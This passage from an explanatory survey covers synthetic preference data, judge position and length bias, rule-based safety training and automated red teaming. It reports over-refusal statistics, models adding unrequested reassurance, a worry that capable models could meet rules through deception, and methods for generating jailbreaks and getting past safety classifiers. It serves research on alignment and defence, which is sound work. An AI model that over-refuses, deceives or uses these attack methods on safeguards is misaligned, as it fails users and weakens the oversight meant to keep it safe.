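| Judge picks the better of the two texts | 63.54 | 60.61 |
| Better text preferred to a slightly degraded copy | 65.35 | 61.17 |

One column averages scores on benchmarks of emotion, role-play, writing and social skills, and the other averages scores on instruction-following, knowledge and reading. UltraFeedback, which helped substantially in 2023, adds almost nothing on the first group. Its answers and grades came from models of that year, and Qwen3-8B is probably too capable to benefit much from them. Grading separate qualities has held up better than the dataset. Peng and colleagues' own judge, which uses a detailed rubric, agreed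 with the majority of human ratings 86% of the time.

Construction can fail, as in the row where human text always wins. Labelling pairs by their source in this way left the model worse on human-preference tasks than no training. Using the rubric, the judge rated the model text better in 77.6% of cases, but the judge was the same model that had written it and may have been biased towards its own text. Letting the judge choose gained 3 points. The best result combined judging with construction. The judge picked the better text, the model wrote a slightly worse copy, and a filter kept only copies that scored close to the original. RLCD made the answers in a pair more different to help a weak judge, but a stronger judge makes it possible to use more similar and more informative pairs.

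Self-rewarding still helped, although the larger Qwen model generated the data, so the method was not quite the original one. In a blind study on 120 prompts, people preferred the degraded-copy model 50% of the time and the self-rewarding model 31% of the time. Peng and colleagues did not include RLCD itself, and none of their benchmarks measures safety.

### Position bias

Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position twice. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, PaLM 2 Large did this on 18% of pairs, Small on 21% and Extra-Small on 56%. In those cases, Large nearly always picked the first answer, while the two smaller models nearly always picked the second.

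Some newer judges still give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a swap test of three inexpensive judges on a set of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts in 142 cases, GPT-4o-mini in 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 908. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second answer both times. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger bias in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first answer in over 99% of matched comparisons. A developer has to test the particular judge, because its age and reputation don't show whether it has this bias.

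If a developer shows each pair only once and always puts, say, the longer answer first, position bias becomes a bias towards long answers. Random order turns it into noise. Averaging over both orders goes further, and for two equally good answers it gives exactly 0.5. But Liu and colleagues show that it has a less obvious cost. They describe a judge like this:

P(judge picks the answer shown first) = sigmoid(γ · x + β)

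Here x is how much better the first answer is, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its bias towards the first position. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first position, which is the share of first picks minus the share of second picks when the answers are equally good. For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's sensitivity by about 1 − D².

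A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it keeps about 36% of its sensitivity. Suppose an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would prefer answer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. The biased judge gives A a 96% chance when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, which still favors A, but a reward model trained on that soft label would learn a score difference of only 0.39.

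The loss is small for most judges. On one dataset, the median among 15 judges kept 93% of its sensitivity after averaging, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. Liu and colleagues propose estimating β for each judge and including it when fitting the scores. This reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts by 14–23% on four datasets. It also replaced claude-v1 with GPT-4 as the top model on one benchmark, in line with human votes.

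*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cruder remedy, which is to record a tie when the judge's preference changes with the order of the responses. With a judge like PaLM 2 Extra-Small, that would turn more than half the pairs into ties, leaving far fewer to train on. *DIAL* (2026) combines several judges after correcting their position bias, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to what people prefer.

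Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from answer order, but the order of the rubric can also affect scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a rubric in a fixed order with scores averaged over balanced orders. Even with the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked answer changed for 21–38% of prompts. Balancing the order did not necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings, because other biases remained.

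### Length bias

Length is harder to correct for than position. Swapping two answers doesn't change their quality, so any effect of order is an error, but a longer answer may really be better. Lee and colleagues' correction, which estimates how raters would choose between answers of equal length, lowers the win rates of both RLAIF and RLHF on summaries by 12 points. The two models' summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, both longer than the fine-tuned model's, so summaries grew by a similar amount whether the labels came from a model or from people.

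This kind of correction fixes the reported win rate but leaves the model's answers as long-winded as before. It also assumes that its statistical model captures how length affects preference. Lee and colleagues think it would be better to train with a penalty that keeps all the models' answers at similar lengths. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise needless length, or cutting answers to a fixed length before judging, though cutting could easily remove the part that made an answer good.

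A developer can also estimate the effect of length from the labels themselves. Liu and colleagues added a term for the ratio of the two answers' lengths to their model of the judge. On its own, it reduced prediction error by 1% or less, far less than the term for position did. Length may still have influenced the judges. If one model always writes long answers and wins because of their length, a higher quality estimate for that model can account for its wins, so adding the length term barely reduces the error. To separate length from quality, a developer needs long and short answers of similar quality from the same model.

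In a self-rewarding loop, nothing outside the model corrects the judge's biases. If the judge slightly prefers long answers, the next version of the model writes longer ones and then grades them itself. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, answer length doubled in only two rounds.

### Synthetic preferences for privacy

Privacy is another reason, besides cost, to replace human preference data. Real prompts can contain medical or other personal details, and a person's choices between answers can reveal their beliefs. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) generates new preference pairs that keep the general pattern of the original data without exposing individual records.

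Their guarantee is differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any set of possible outputs S, the algorithm must satisfy:

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given D′) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 2, including one person's record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

The method turns each private comparison into a list of numbers describing how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one. It compresses these lists, groups similar ones into five clusters, and trains a simple reward model for each cluster, adding random noise at each stage. The clusters are meant to capture different tastes, such as a preference for brevity or for detail. The method then uses only public prompts. A language model writes five answers to each prompt, the method picks a cluster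 at random in proportion to its size, and that cluster's reward model selects the best and worst answers. Developers can reuse the resulting pairs to train any number of models without further loss of privacy.

On Anthropic's dialogue data with ε = 2, a small model trained on the synthetic pairs beat the dataset's preferred answers 56.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Private training on the real data reached 37.0%, and non-private training on it reached 38.7%. Most of the gain had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred synthetic answers, at 55.2%. It therefore came largely from a newer model having written those answers, and doesn't show that the synthetic labels were better than the human ones. Training on the preference pairs added just over one percentage point on dialogue and 6 points on summaries.

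Results with other models support this reading. For Llama-3-8B on another dataset, with ε = 4, private training on real data reached 45.8%. Training on synthetic data reached 60.3% when a Qwen model wrote the answers and 42.3% when a Llama model did. Gao and Yang report that their method stays ahead in tests that hold the prompts or the answer-writing model constant, but the choice of that model clearly makes a large difference.

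To test the privacy in practice, they ran an attack designed to detect whether a given record was in the training data. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the attack scored 70 against a Qwen model trained privately on real data and 51 against one trained on synthetic pairs. It also scored 51 when they generated the pairs without noise, so replacing the text was enough protection against this attack, and the noise is there to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

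## Generating data from written rules

Most of the judges described so far worked from short, general instructions, so their labels largely reflected their own preferences. Developers often want more specific behaviour, such as refusals that don't scold the user. They can write rules describing that behaviour and have a model generate training data from them. Supporters claim this makes training transparent, because anyone can read the rules, and cheap to change, because editing a rule costs less than relabelling a dataset. How far either claim holds depends on how developers use the rules in training.

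### Critiques, revisions and labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They began with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it went along with most requests. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended a fictitious app. The researchers then prompted the same model to criticise its answer using a written principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. The model identified the invasion of privacy in its critique and advised against it in the new answer.

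The model revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

For the preference labels, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model chose between them under a principle from a second list of 16. One of these tells the judge to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLAIF. Helpfulness still depended on people, as the counts show:

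| Data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to elicit harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | 0 |
| Preference labels on harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Preference labels on helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra harmful prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Extra ordinary prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 474,300 |

When the judge reasoned before choosing, it nearly always gave one response a probability close to 100%, and models trained on those labels gave extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. At 60%, the reward model learns a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, between the two responses, compared with 4.6 at 99%.

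Crowdworkers who chatted with the models found the final one more harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, without much loss of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the other model tended to say that it couldn't answer. However, the comparison favoured the final model, because the evaluators were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the people who labelled the other model's training data had often rewarded evasive answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can move a model to a new standard quickly, but weaker evidence that a model applies a given standard better than people do.

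### Breaking a policy into true-or-false statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted tighter control, so in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* they split a policy into propositions, statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it complies with some part of the request. Rules then rank the combinations of true and false propositions. For a malware request, the ideal is a brief apology and a refusal with no moralising. For a request to classify a hateful text, refusing counts as a fault.

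A judge model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and the reward adds these up:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons that contain no unsafe requests. Each weight w sets how much one proposition counts. The real system used 18 to 23 features for each type of request, but three are enough to see how it works. The scores and weights here are invented:

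| Answer to a malware request | Helpfulness score | Refuses (weight +1) | Judgmental (weight −2) | Complies (weight −3) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.48 |
| Working code | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.95 |

On helpfulness alone the working code would win easily. With the propositions added, it comes last.

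To find the weights, the researchers needed answers whose ranking they already knew. They had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserved a refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two with deliberate faults and one that complied. This resembles RLCD, which also produced good and bad answers on purpose. For every pair in which the rules rank answer a above answer b, the loss is:

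loss = max(0, 1 + reward(b) − reward(a))

In the table, the polite refusal scores 1.90 higher than the scolding one, more than the required margin of 1, so the loss is zero. The scolding refusal scores only 0.47 higher than the code, so the loss is 0.53, and fitting would probably make the weight on complying more negative. With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The researchers tuned the judge's prompts using just 518 human-labelled answers, but the judge had to be large. The smallest one classified 43.8% of propositions correctly, which is worse than a coin toss, while the second largest managed 74.8% and the largest 93.6%.

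The human-feedback baseline was trained on feedback from annotators who had worked with the same policy for months. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from a human evaluation on 353 prompts. The last column comes from an automated check on 790 requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Those requests are from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

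| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score | Safe answers to flagged WildChat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Plus human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Plus Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of the first two columns, 2ab / (a + b), as their main measure. It weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, which is why a model with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human safety data. The Rule-Based Rewards model gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of the flagged requests, and the human-data model to 0.2%. A developer who worries far more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

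Some of the baseline's over-refusal came from how the team collected the data. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the data gave hardly any evidence that refusing could be wrong. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained again, and the table shows the results after this fix. A better-balanced human dataset might have closed more of the gap. But Rule-Based Rewards avoid this failure because they penalise every needless refusal the model produces in training.

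### A rubric for every prompt

Propositions like these suit a policy that covers many similar requests, whereas a rubric covers a single prompt. In Lambert's example, a user wants five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has ten criteria, of which five are hard rules, such as naming exactly five objects from different cultures and periods, and five are principles about clarity and style.

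Language models commonly write these rubrics. One published template for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. For the earlier question about toxic gas from household cleaners, a rubric might give 5 points for naming a dangerous combination, 4 for saying what to do after exposure and 2 for plain wording, and subtract 2 for lecturing the user. The helpful answer would score 11, and a plainly worded refusal that lectures would score 0. An answer that also explained how to produce as much gas as possible would still score 11 unless the rubric included a penalty for that.

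According to Lambert, training with rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Those gains are not evidence that it makes models safer. Rubrics also add to the cost, because each prompt needs its own list of criteria before training starts. To reduce that cost, developers often start with one general rubric for a subject and have a model adapt it to each prompt.

### Teaching the rules themselves

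Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards train a model on answers and scores, without requiring it to learn the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the rules so that it uses them in its reasoning. The developers start with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. For each safety-related prompt, they place the relevant part of the specification before the request, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the specification filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge that still has access to the specification.

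Deleting the specification from the prompt makes the model learn it. Suppose the generated reasoning for the cleaners question includes the point that the policy allows safety information but forbids recipes for weapons. The model could copy this if the policy text were still in the prompt, but without the text it can predict that reasoning only if its weights have stored the policy. Deployment also takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to read pages of rules before each reply.

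OpenAI used this method on its o-series models. It reports that o1 resisted more adversarial prompts than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless ones. These models differ in much more than safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), a small outside test, found mixed results. On 20 harmful adversarial prompts, o1 avoided unsafe answers 17 times and GPT-4o 13 times. On 20 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, o1 refused two and GPT-4o none. With so few cases, chance could account for either difference.

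Other groups have reproduced the method with open models. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) has the model reflect on its own reasoning and give it a safety score between 0 and 1, keeps the examples that pass, then trains on them without the guidelines. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, ran the most extensive test, pairing 7 teacher models with 6 student models. Larger teachers wrote safer training examples but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. Qwen 2.5 14B lost 48–57% of its score on general tests after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

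Pathmanathan and Huang also drew eight answers to each harmful prompt. On many of the prompts where a student's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of its eight answers were safe, so the students could reason about safety but did so unreliably. Internally, the unsafe answers looked more like those of the original model before safety training. Choosing the answer least like the original model's reduced the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer (the attack success rate) by 28–35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on general tests by 8–11%. One caveat is that the same Llama Guard model filtered the training data and graded the results. Also, OpenAI's o-series models learned from reasoning written by a model of their own kind, so students of a different model may retain more of their old behaviour.

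For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the generation method and changed the reward. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), two judges score each answer from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks a question whose answer could help with either research or an attack. A full technical answer might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety (these numbers are invented), for a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, also for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous detail might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two.

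In an experiment where the two models differed only in their safety training, the model trained with this approach gave safer answers to such ambiguous prompts and about equally safe answers to openly malicious ones. Helpfulness on the malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. A change in how the model refuses could account for much of that increase, because a hard refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2.

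### Filters trained on generated examples

A developer can also train a separate model to block dangerous exchanges, leaving the main model unchanged. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using a constitution that lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, then translated and rephrased them to add variety. Anthropic used these examples to train one filter for users' messages and another for the model's output.

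The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 generated adversarial prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. An earlier version had withstood about 3,000 hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions, but it refused far too many harmless requests. In a later public challenge to the improved version, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

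The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens every exchange with a check that takes little compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell to 0.05%, and the system used a fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. These results are stronger than those of any other method here, but the task is narrower. The filters only have to recognise a few kinds of very dangerous content, and the rules for that are unusually easy to write.

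### From a long specification to training pairs

Published specifications are long, and their rules interact. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically turns such a document into preference pairs, starting from OpenAI's specification. A model tags each rule by topic, the stage of a conversation it governs and whether it encourages or forbids something. The system then samples sets of 8 to 13 rules to act as small specifications, and ranks the rules in each set by priority in case they conflict.

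Several models then play against each other. A planner chooses a strategy, an attacker writes a request meant to provoke a violation, and a defender tries to help the user without breaking a rule. A judge checks the answer. If the defender breaks a rule within five turns, its answer becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair, and the target model, which is shown the rules, writes the preferred one. The attacker and defender then swap roles. As the defender, GPT-5.2 broke the rules so rarely that it produced few usable pairs, and the researchers chose a model from the GLM family instead.

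Wang and colleagues built ten small specifications and trained three open models on each, using 277 to 720 pairs per training run. Compliance improved for every specification and every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. Each pair cost about 3.8 cents to generate, so all 5,700 pairs would have cost around $218. At Lambert's lowest price of $1 each, human labels alone would have cost $5,700.

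Following a specification better did not make the models safe in general. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, Llama's rate of unsafe answers started at 59% and ended between 42% and 59%, depending on the specification. The published percentages are nearly all multiples of 1/59, so this test apparently used 59 prompts. Many of the changes therefore amount to three or four answers. GPT-4o-mini graded compliance with the specifications, using test cases that other models had helped write, so the results mostly show that models can train other models to satisfy a model's interpretation of the rules.

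### Vague rules and literal judges

Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of human labels teach a model, whereas a list of principles fits on a page. This is an advantage because critics can object to a published rule. But the principles describe the model's behaviour only if the judge applies them as a person would, and a vague rule leaves most of the interpretation to the judge.

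In the same paper, varying the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were, which suggests that the wording of the principles may matter less than it appears to. This is a weak test, because many of the principles were near-copies of one another. Still, if a few general principles do as well as 16, the revisions probably depend mostly on what the model had already learned about harm. The results for critiques also support this, since the revisions improved even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well without them.

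Precise propositions are much easier to audit, since a person can check, for example, whether an answer contains an apology. But they only work for behaviour that someone can describe precisely. Mu and colleagues expect difficulty with tasks such as judging whether an essay is good, and suggest using rules for clear-cut faults and human preferences for the rest. Rubrics lose some of this transparency because there can be too many criteria to read. A set of 100,000 prompts with ten criteria each has a million criteria, most of them written by a model, and reading them all is as impractical as reading a million labels.

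Training can also make a model apply a sensible rule indiscriminately. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained for too long became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to most replies to harmful prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model firmly rejected the idea and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". A judge that rewards kindness will tend to reward this sentence whether or not the user needs comforting. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

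In one of OpenAI's experiments, some human annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to somebody in another country. Their instructions had not covered this. Only some annotators made the mistake, but a judge model with the same tendency would probably make it nearly every time.

### Conflicting rules

Choosing principles at random is a poor way to handle conflicts between them, as an example in *Constitutional AI* shows. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should warn that theft is illegal, although it already does, and the rewrite adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final answer leaves the law out. Each critique makes sense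 under some principle, but the fourth reverses the third, so the answer depends on which principle came last.

SpecAlign avoids this by ranking rules in a fixed order. Rules about the model's basic purpose outrank rules about handling requests, and prohibitions outrank encouragements. The outcome is predictable, but a strict order ignores the probability and size of each harm. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of breaking a higher-ranking rule, which would do 50 units of harm, and the alternative has a 99% chance of breaking a lower-ranking rule, which would do 1 unit. The expected harms are 0.5 and 0.99, so the first action is better, but a model that always protects the higher-ranking rule would choose the second.

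A commenter on a blog post about deliberative alignment asked how a model should act when every option might break some rule. Developers can leave such cases to the model's common sense or try to spell out every trade-off in advance, but the commenter trusted neither approach. OpenAI's method of multiplying helpfulness by safety is a partial answer, since a minor violation lowers the score less than a serious one, but a judge must still rate how serious each violation is.

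### When the rule itself is wrong

Better training doesn't help if the model is already following a bad rule. OpenAI's older policy required models to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows that under this policy, o3 fully answered a request for the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge when it was phrased in neutral engineering language, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. More examples generated from the old rule would have taught the same behaviour more thoroughly. OpenAI instead rewrote the policy, so the test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier.

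Some gaps are harder to find because the missing knowledge isn't written down. Another reader of the same post described machines with official limits on speed or pressure. Experienced operators know the machines can safely exceed these limits in an emergency, but they pass this on by word of mouth, and it isn't in the manuals. A model trained only on the manuals would keep to the limits even in an emergency.

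*On Deliberative Alignment*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that deliberative alignment helps get a model to follow a fixed set of rules but doesn't address the separate problem of finding rules that one would want it to follow. The post calls the method good work for everyday purposes such as resisting adversarial prompts, but describes relying on it as the main strategy for much more capable systems as frightening. Because a model both writes and judges the examples, a mistake in the initial setup could grow with each round of training. A capable model might also satisfy the text of the rules in ways nobody wanted, including deception.

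OpenAI compares the results with human evaluations outside the training loop. But according to the post, people will catch only the problems they can recognise, which are mostly those that other methods already catch. The worry about much more capable systems is hard to test in advance, but the o3 case already supports the narrower point about rules and the people who write them.

### What it costs to change a rule

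When OpenAI's researchers improved the prompt for one proposition, the change applied at once to every answer the judge scored. With human labels, new instructions can mean throwing away old data or collecting it again, and researchers may not notice a mistake until training has finished. Rules can also compensate for an outdated dataset. Mu and colleagues added Rule-Based Rewards to a reward model trained on old safety data, and the resulting model was safer and had an over-refusal rate about 10 points lower.

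Generating the data is a small part of the work of changing a rule. Developers also have to retune the judge's prompts against human-labelled examples, run the training again and check that nothing else has changed. With Rule-Based Rewards, even changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in training shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, so a correct edit to a rule can have an unexpected effect. A separate filter is the easiest to update, because developers can retrain it without changing the main model.

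### Who writes the rules and what people still do

In practice, the developers write the rules. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, for research purposes, and thought that a wider group should revise them later. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant parties have already agreed on a policy and do not address how they should reach agreement. Wang and colleagues warn that their method gives more power to whoever writes the specification, since a model trained on a biased document may reproduce the bias. This warning applies to all these methods, because thousands of annotators with different opinions act as an accidental check on a company's preferences, and automatic generation from a single document removes that check.

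People still do much of the work. They wrote the 42,496 adversarial prompts that Constitutional AI started with, and they compared answers for helpfulness. They also labelled the 518 answers used to tune OpenAI's judge. Researchers who knew the policy well graded the final models without knowing which model they were grading. These tasks take fewer hours than labelling every answer, but most of them need people who understand the policy, and a single mistake affects far more data.

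## Generating adversarial prompts

Constitutional AI still needed people to write its first adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make a model misbehave. Searching for such prompts is known as red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with human feedback, but size made little difference for the other types of model. A developer who relies on people therefore pays more for each failure it finds as its models get better. Having models write the attacks avoids much of that cost, but the attacks are useful as training data only if they are varied and scored correctly.

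### How the loop works

Automated red teaming repeats a cycle. An attacker model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a failure. A validity check throws out prompts that break the rules of the exercise. The developer then retrains the target on the prompts that caused failures, often paired with safe answers from another model, and starts again with the improved target.

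Without the validity check, the loop can make the target less safe. Suppose the attacker receives the harmless question about toxic gas from household cleaners and earns a reward if the target refuses. The attacker can earn that reward most easily by turning the question into a request for help with poisoning someone. The target should refuse that request, but the loop would record the refusal as a mistake and train the target to comply.

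In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this loop at DeepMind. They looked for questions that drew offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and used a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text to judge the replies. In the simplest version, they gave a language model the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Only 18,444 of the 500,000 questions it wrote (3.7%) drew offensive replies, but nobody had to write any test questions.

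The researchers then tried three ways to raise the rate. One was to put five of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had worked. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(10r), where r is the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A question with an r of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with an r of 0.1. This method drew more offensive replies, and the questions stayed about as varied. Fine-tuning the attacker on the successful questions worked about as well but made the questions less varied.

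Reinforcement learning had the highest success rate. With the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as difficult and varied as 2,598 questions written by paid people. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models tend to find different failures, so a developer should use both.

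### Why attackers repeat themselves

If the reward depends only on success, an attacker that has found one reliable prompt gains nothing by looking for another. The simplest remedy is to pay for novelty as well:

reward = success + λ × novelty

Novelty is high when a prompt is unlike earlier ones, and λ sets how much novelty adds to the score. Suppose λ is 0.5 and (with invented numbers) one kind of prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%. When both are new, with a novelty of 1, they score 1.4 and 1.1, so the first is the better choice. After many repeats, the first kind's novelty falls to 0.1 and its score to 0.95, which is below the second kind's 1.1, so the second becomes the better choice. If λ were 5, a completely new prompt that never worked would score 5 and beat a familiar one that always worked, so λ needs tuning.

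Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used a reward of this kind, measuring novelty by both overlap in wording with all earlier prompts and similarity in meaning. They also kept a penalty for drifting from natural language and added a small bonus for randomness. The attacker's prompts became much more varied and succeeded at least as often as before. They succeeded more often than before against chatbots trained to follow instructions, probably because successes were rare there and the attacker had to explore to find them.

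Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices less predictable, increased the variety of prompts, but variety stayed far below the level reached with novelty rewards. Random sampling keeps no record of earlier prompts, so it can keep returning to the same few. A stronger penalty for drift also increased variety but made the prompts less successful.

The attacker, which has only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that had scored 0% on a standard toxicity test. The published examples make this less impressive. In one, the prompt asks about playing college football, and the reply is that college football is not a real or safe activity. The judge gave this reply a 51% chance of being toxic. In another, rated at 85%, the reply is that children cannot do anything for their parents. These replies are silly,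 and perhaps rude, but they look more like over-refusal than hate speech. An attacker that searches widely will also find replies that the judge wrongly rates as toxic.

### Searching a grid

A novelty reward pushes the attacker away from old prompts but doesn't determine which subjects it covers. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sets the coverage in advance with a grid that pairs ten kinds of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells keeps only the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

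At each step the method takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it to suit another. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one produced by the second cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe answer. Prompts that work for one risk often need only small changes to work for another, and the method did worse when the researchers had it write every prompt from scratch.

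After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. This attack success rate counts only the final prompts. A filter discarded about 24% of the rewrites because they were too similar to the prompt they came from. Without the filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the dataset was worse because similarity within the grid (on a scale from 0 to 1) nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79.

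The choice of target also affects how well the prompts work on other models. Prompts developed against Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, whereas those developed against Mistral 7B, an easier target, worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. It seems better to develop attacks against a model that is hard to break.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the method to produce training data. They filled 15 grids with prompts against Llama 2 7B Chat, had a larger Llama model write refusals for 1,200 of the 1,500 prompts, and fine-tuned the target on these. On the other 300 prompts, the share that drew unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, the share reached 39%. The model had learned to resist attacks like those it had seen, but the new search still found others that worked. The 39% figure is the better guide to safety because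 real attackers can also adapt. Further rounds of training might well have lowered it, but the researchers did not test this.

### Borrowing tactics from users

Rainbow Teaming uses ten hand-picked attack styles, and real users may have thought of many more. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) therefore drew its tactics from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Its researchers picked out 16,854 prompts that appeared to have got past a model's safety training, read about 200 of them and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then found 105,438 uses of a tactic across the whole set, which the team grouped into 5,688 distinct kinds of tactic by merging near-duplicates. The users' prompts combined 6.3 tactics on average, compared with about 2 in three public safety datasets.

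A language model generates new attacks by rewriting a plainly harmful request using a random selection of these tactics. One filter then removes off-topic prompts, and another removes those that no longer ask for anything dangerous.

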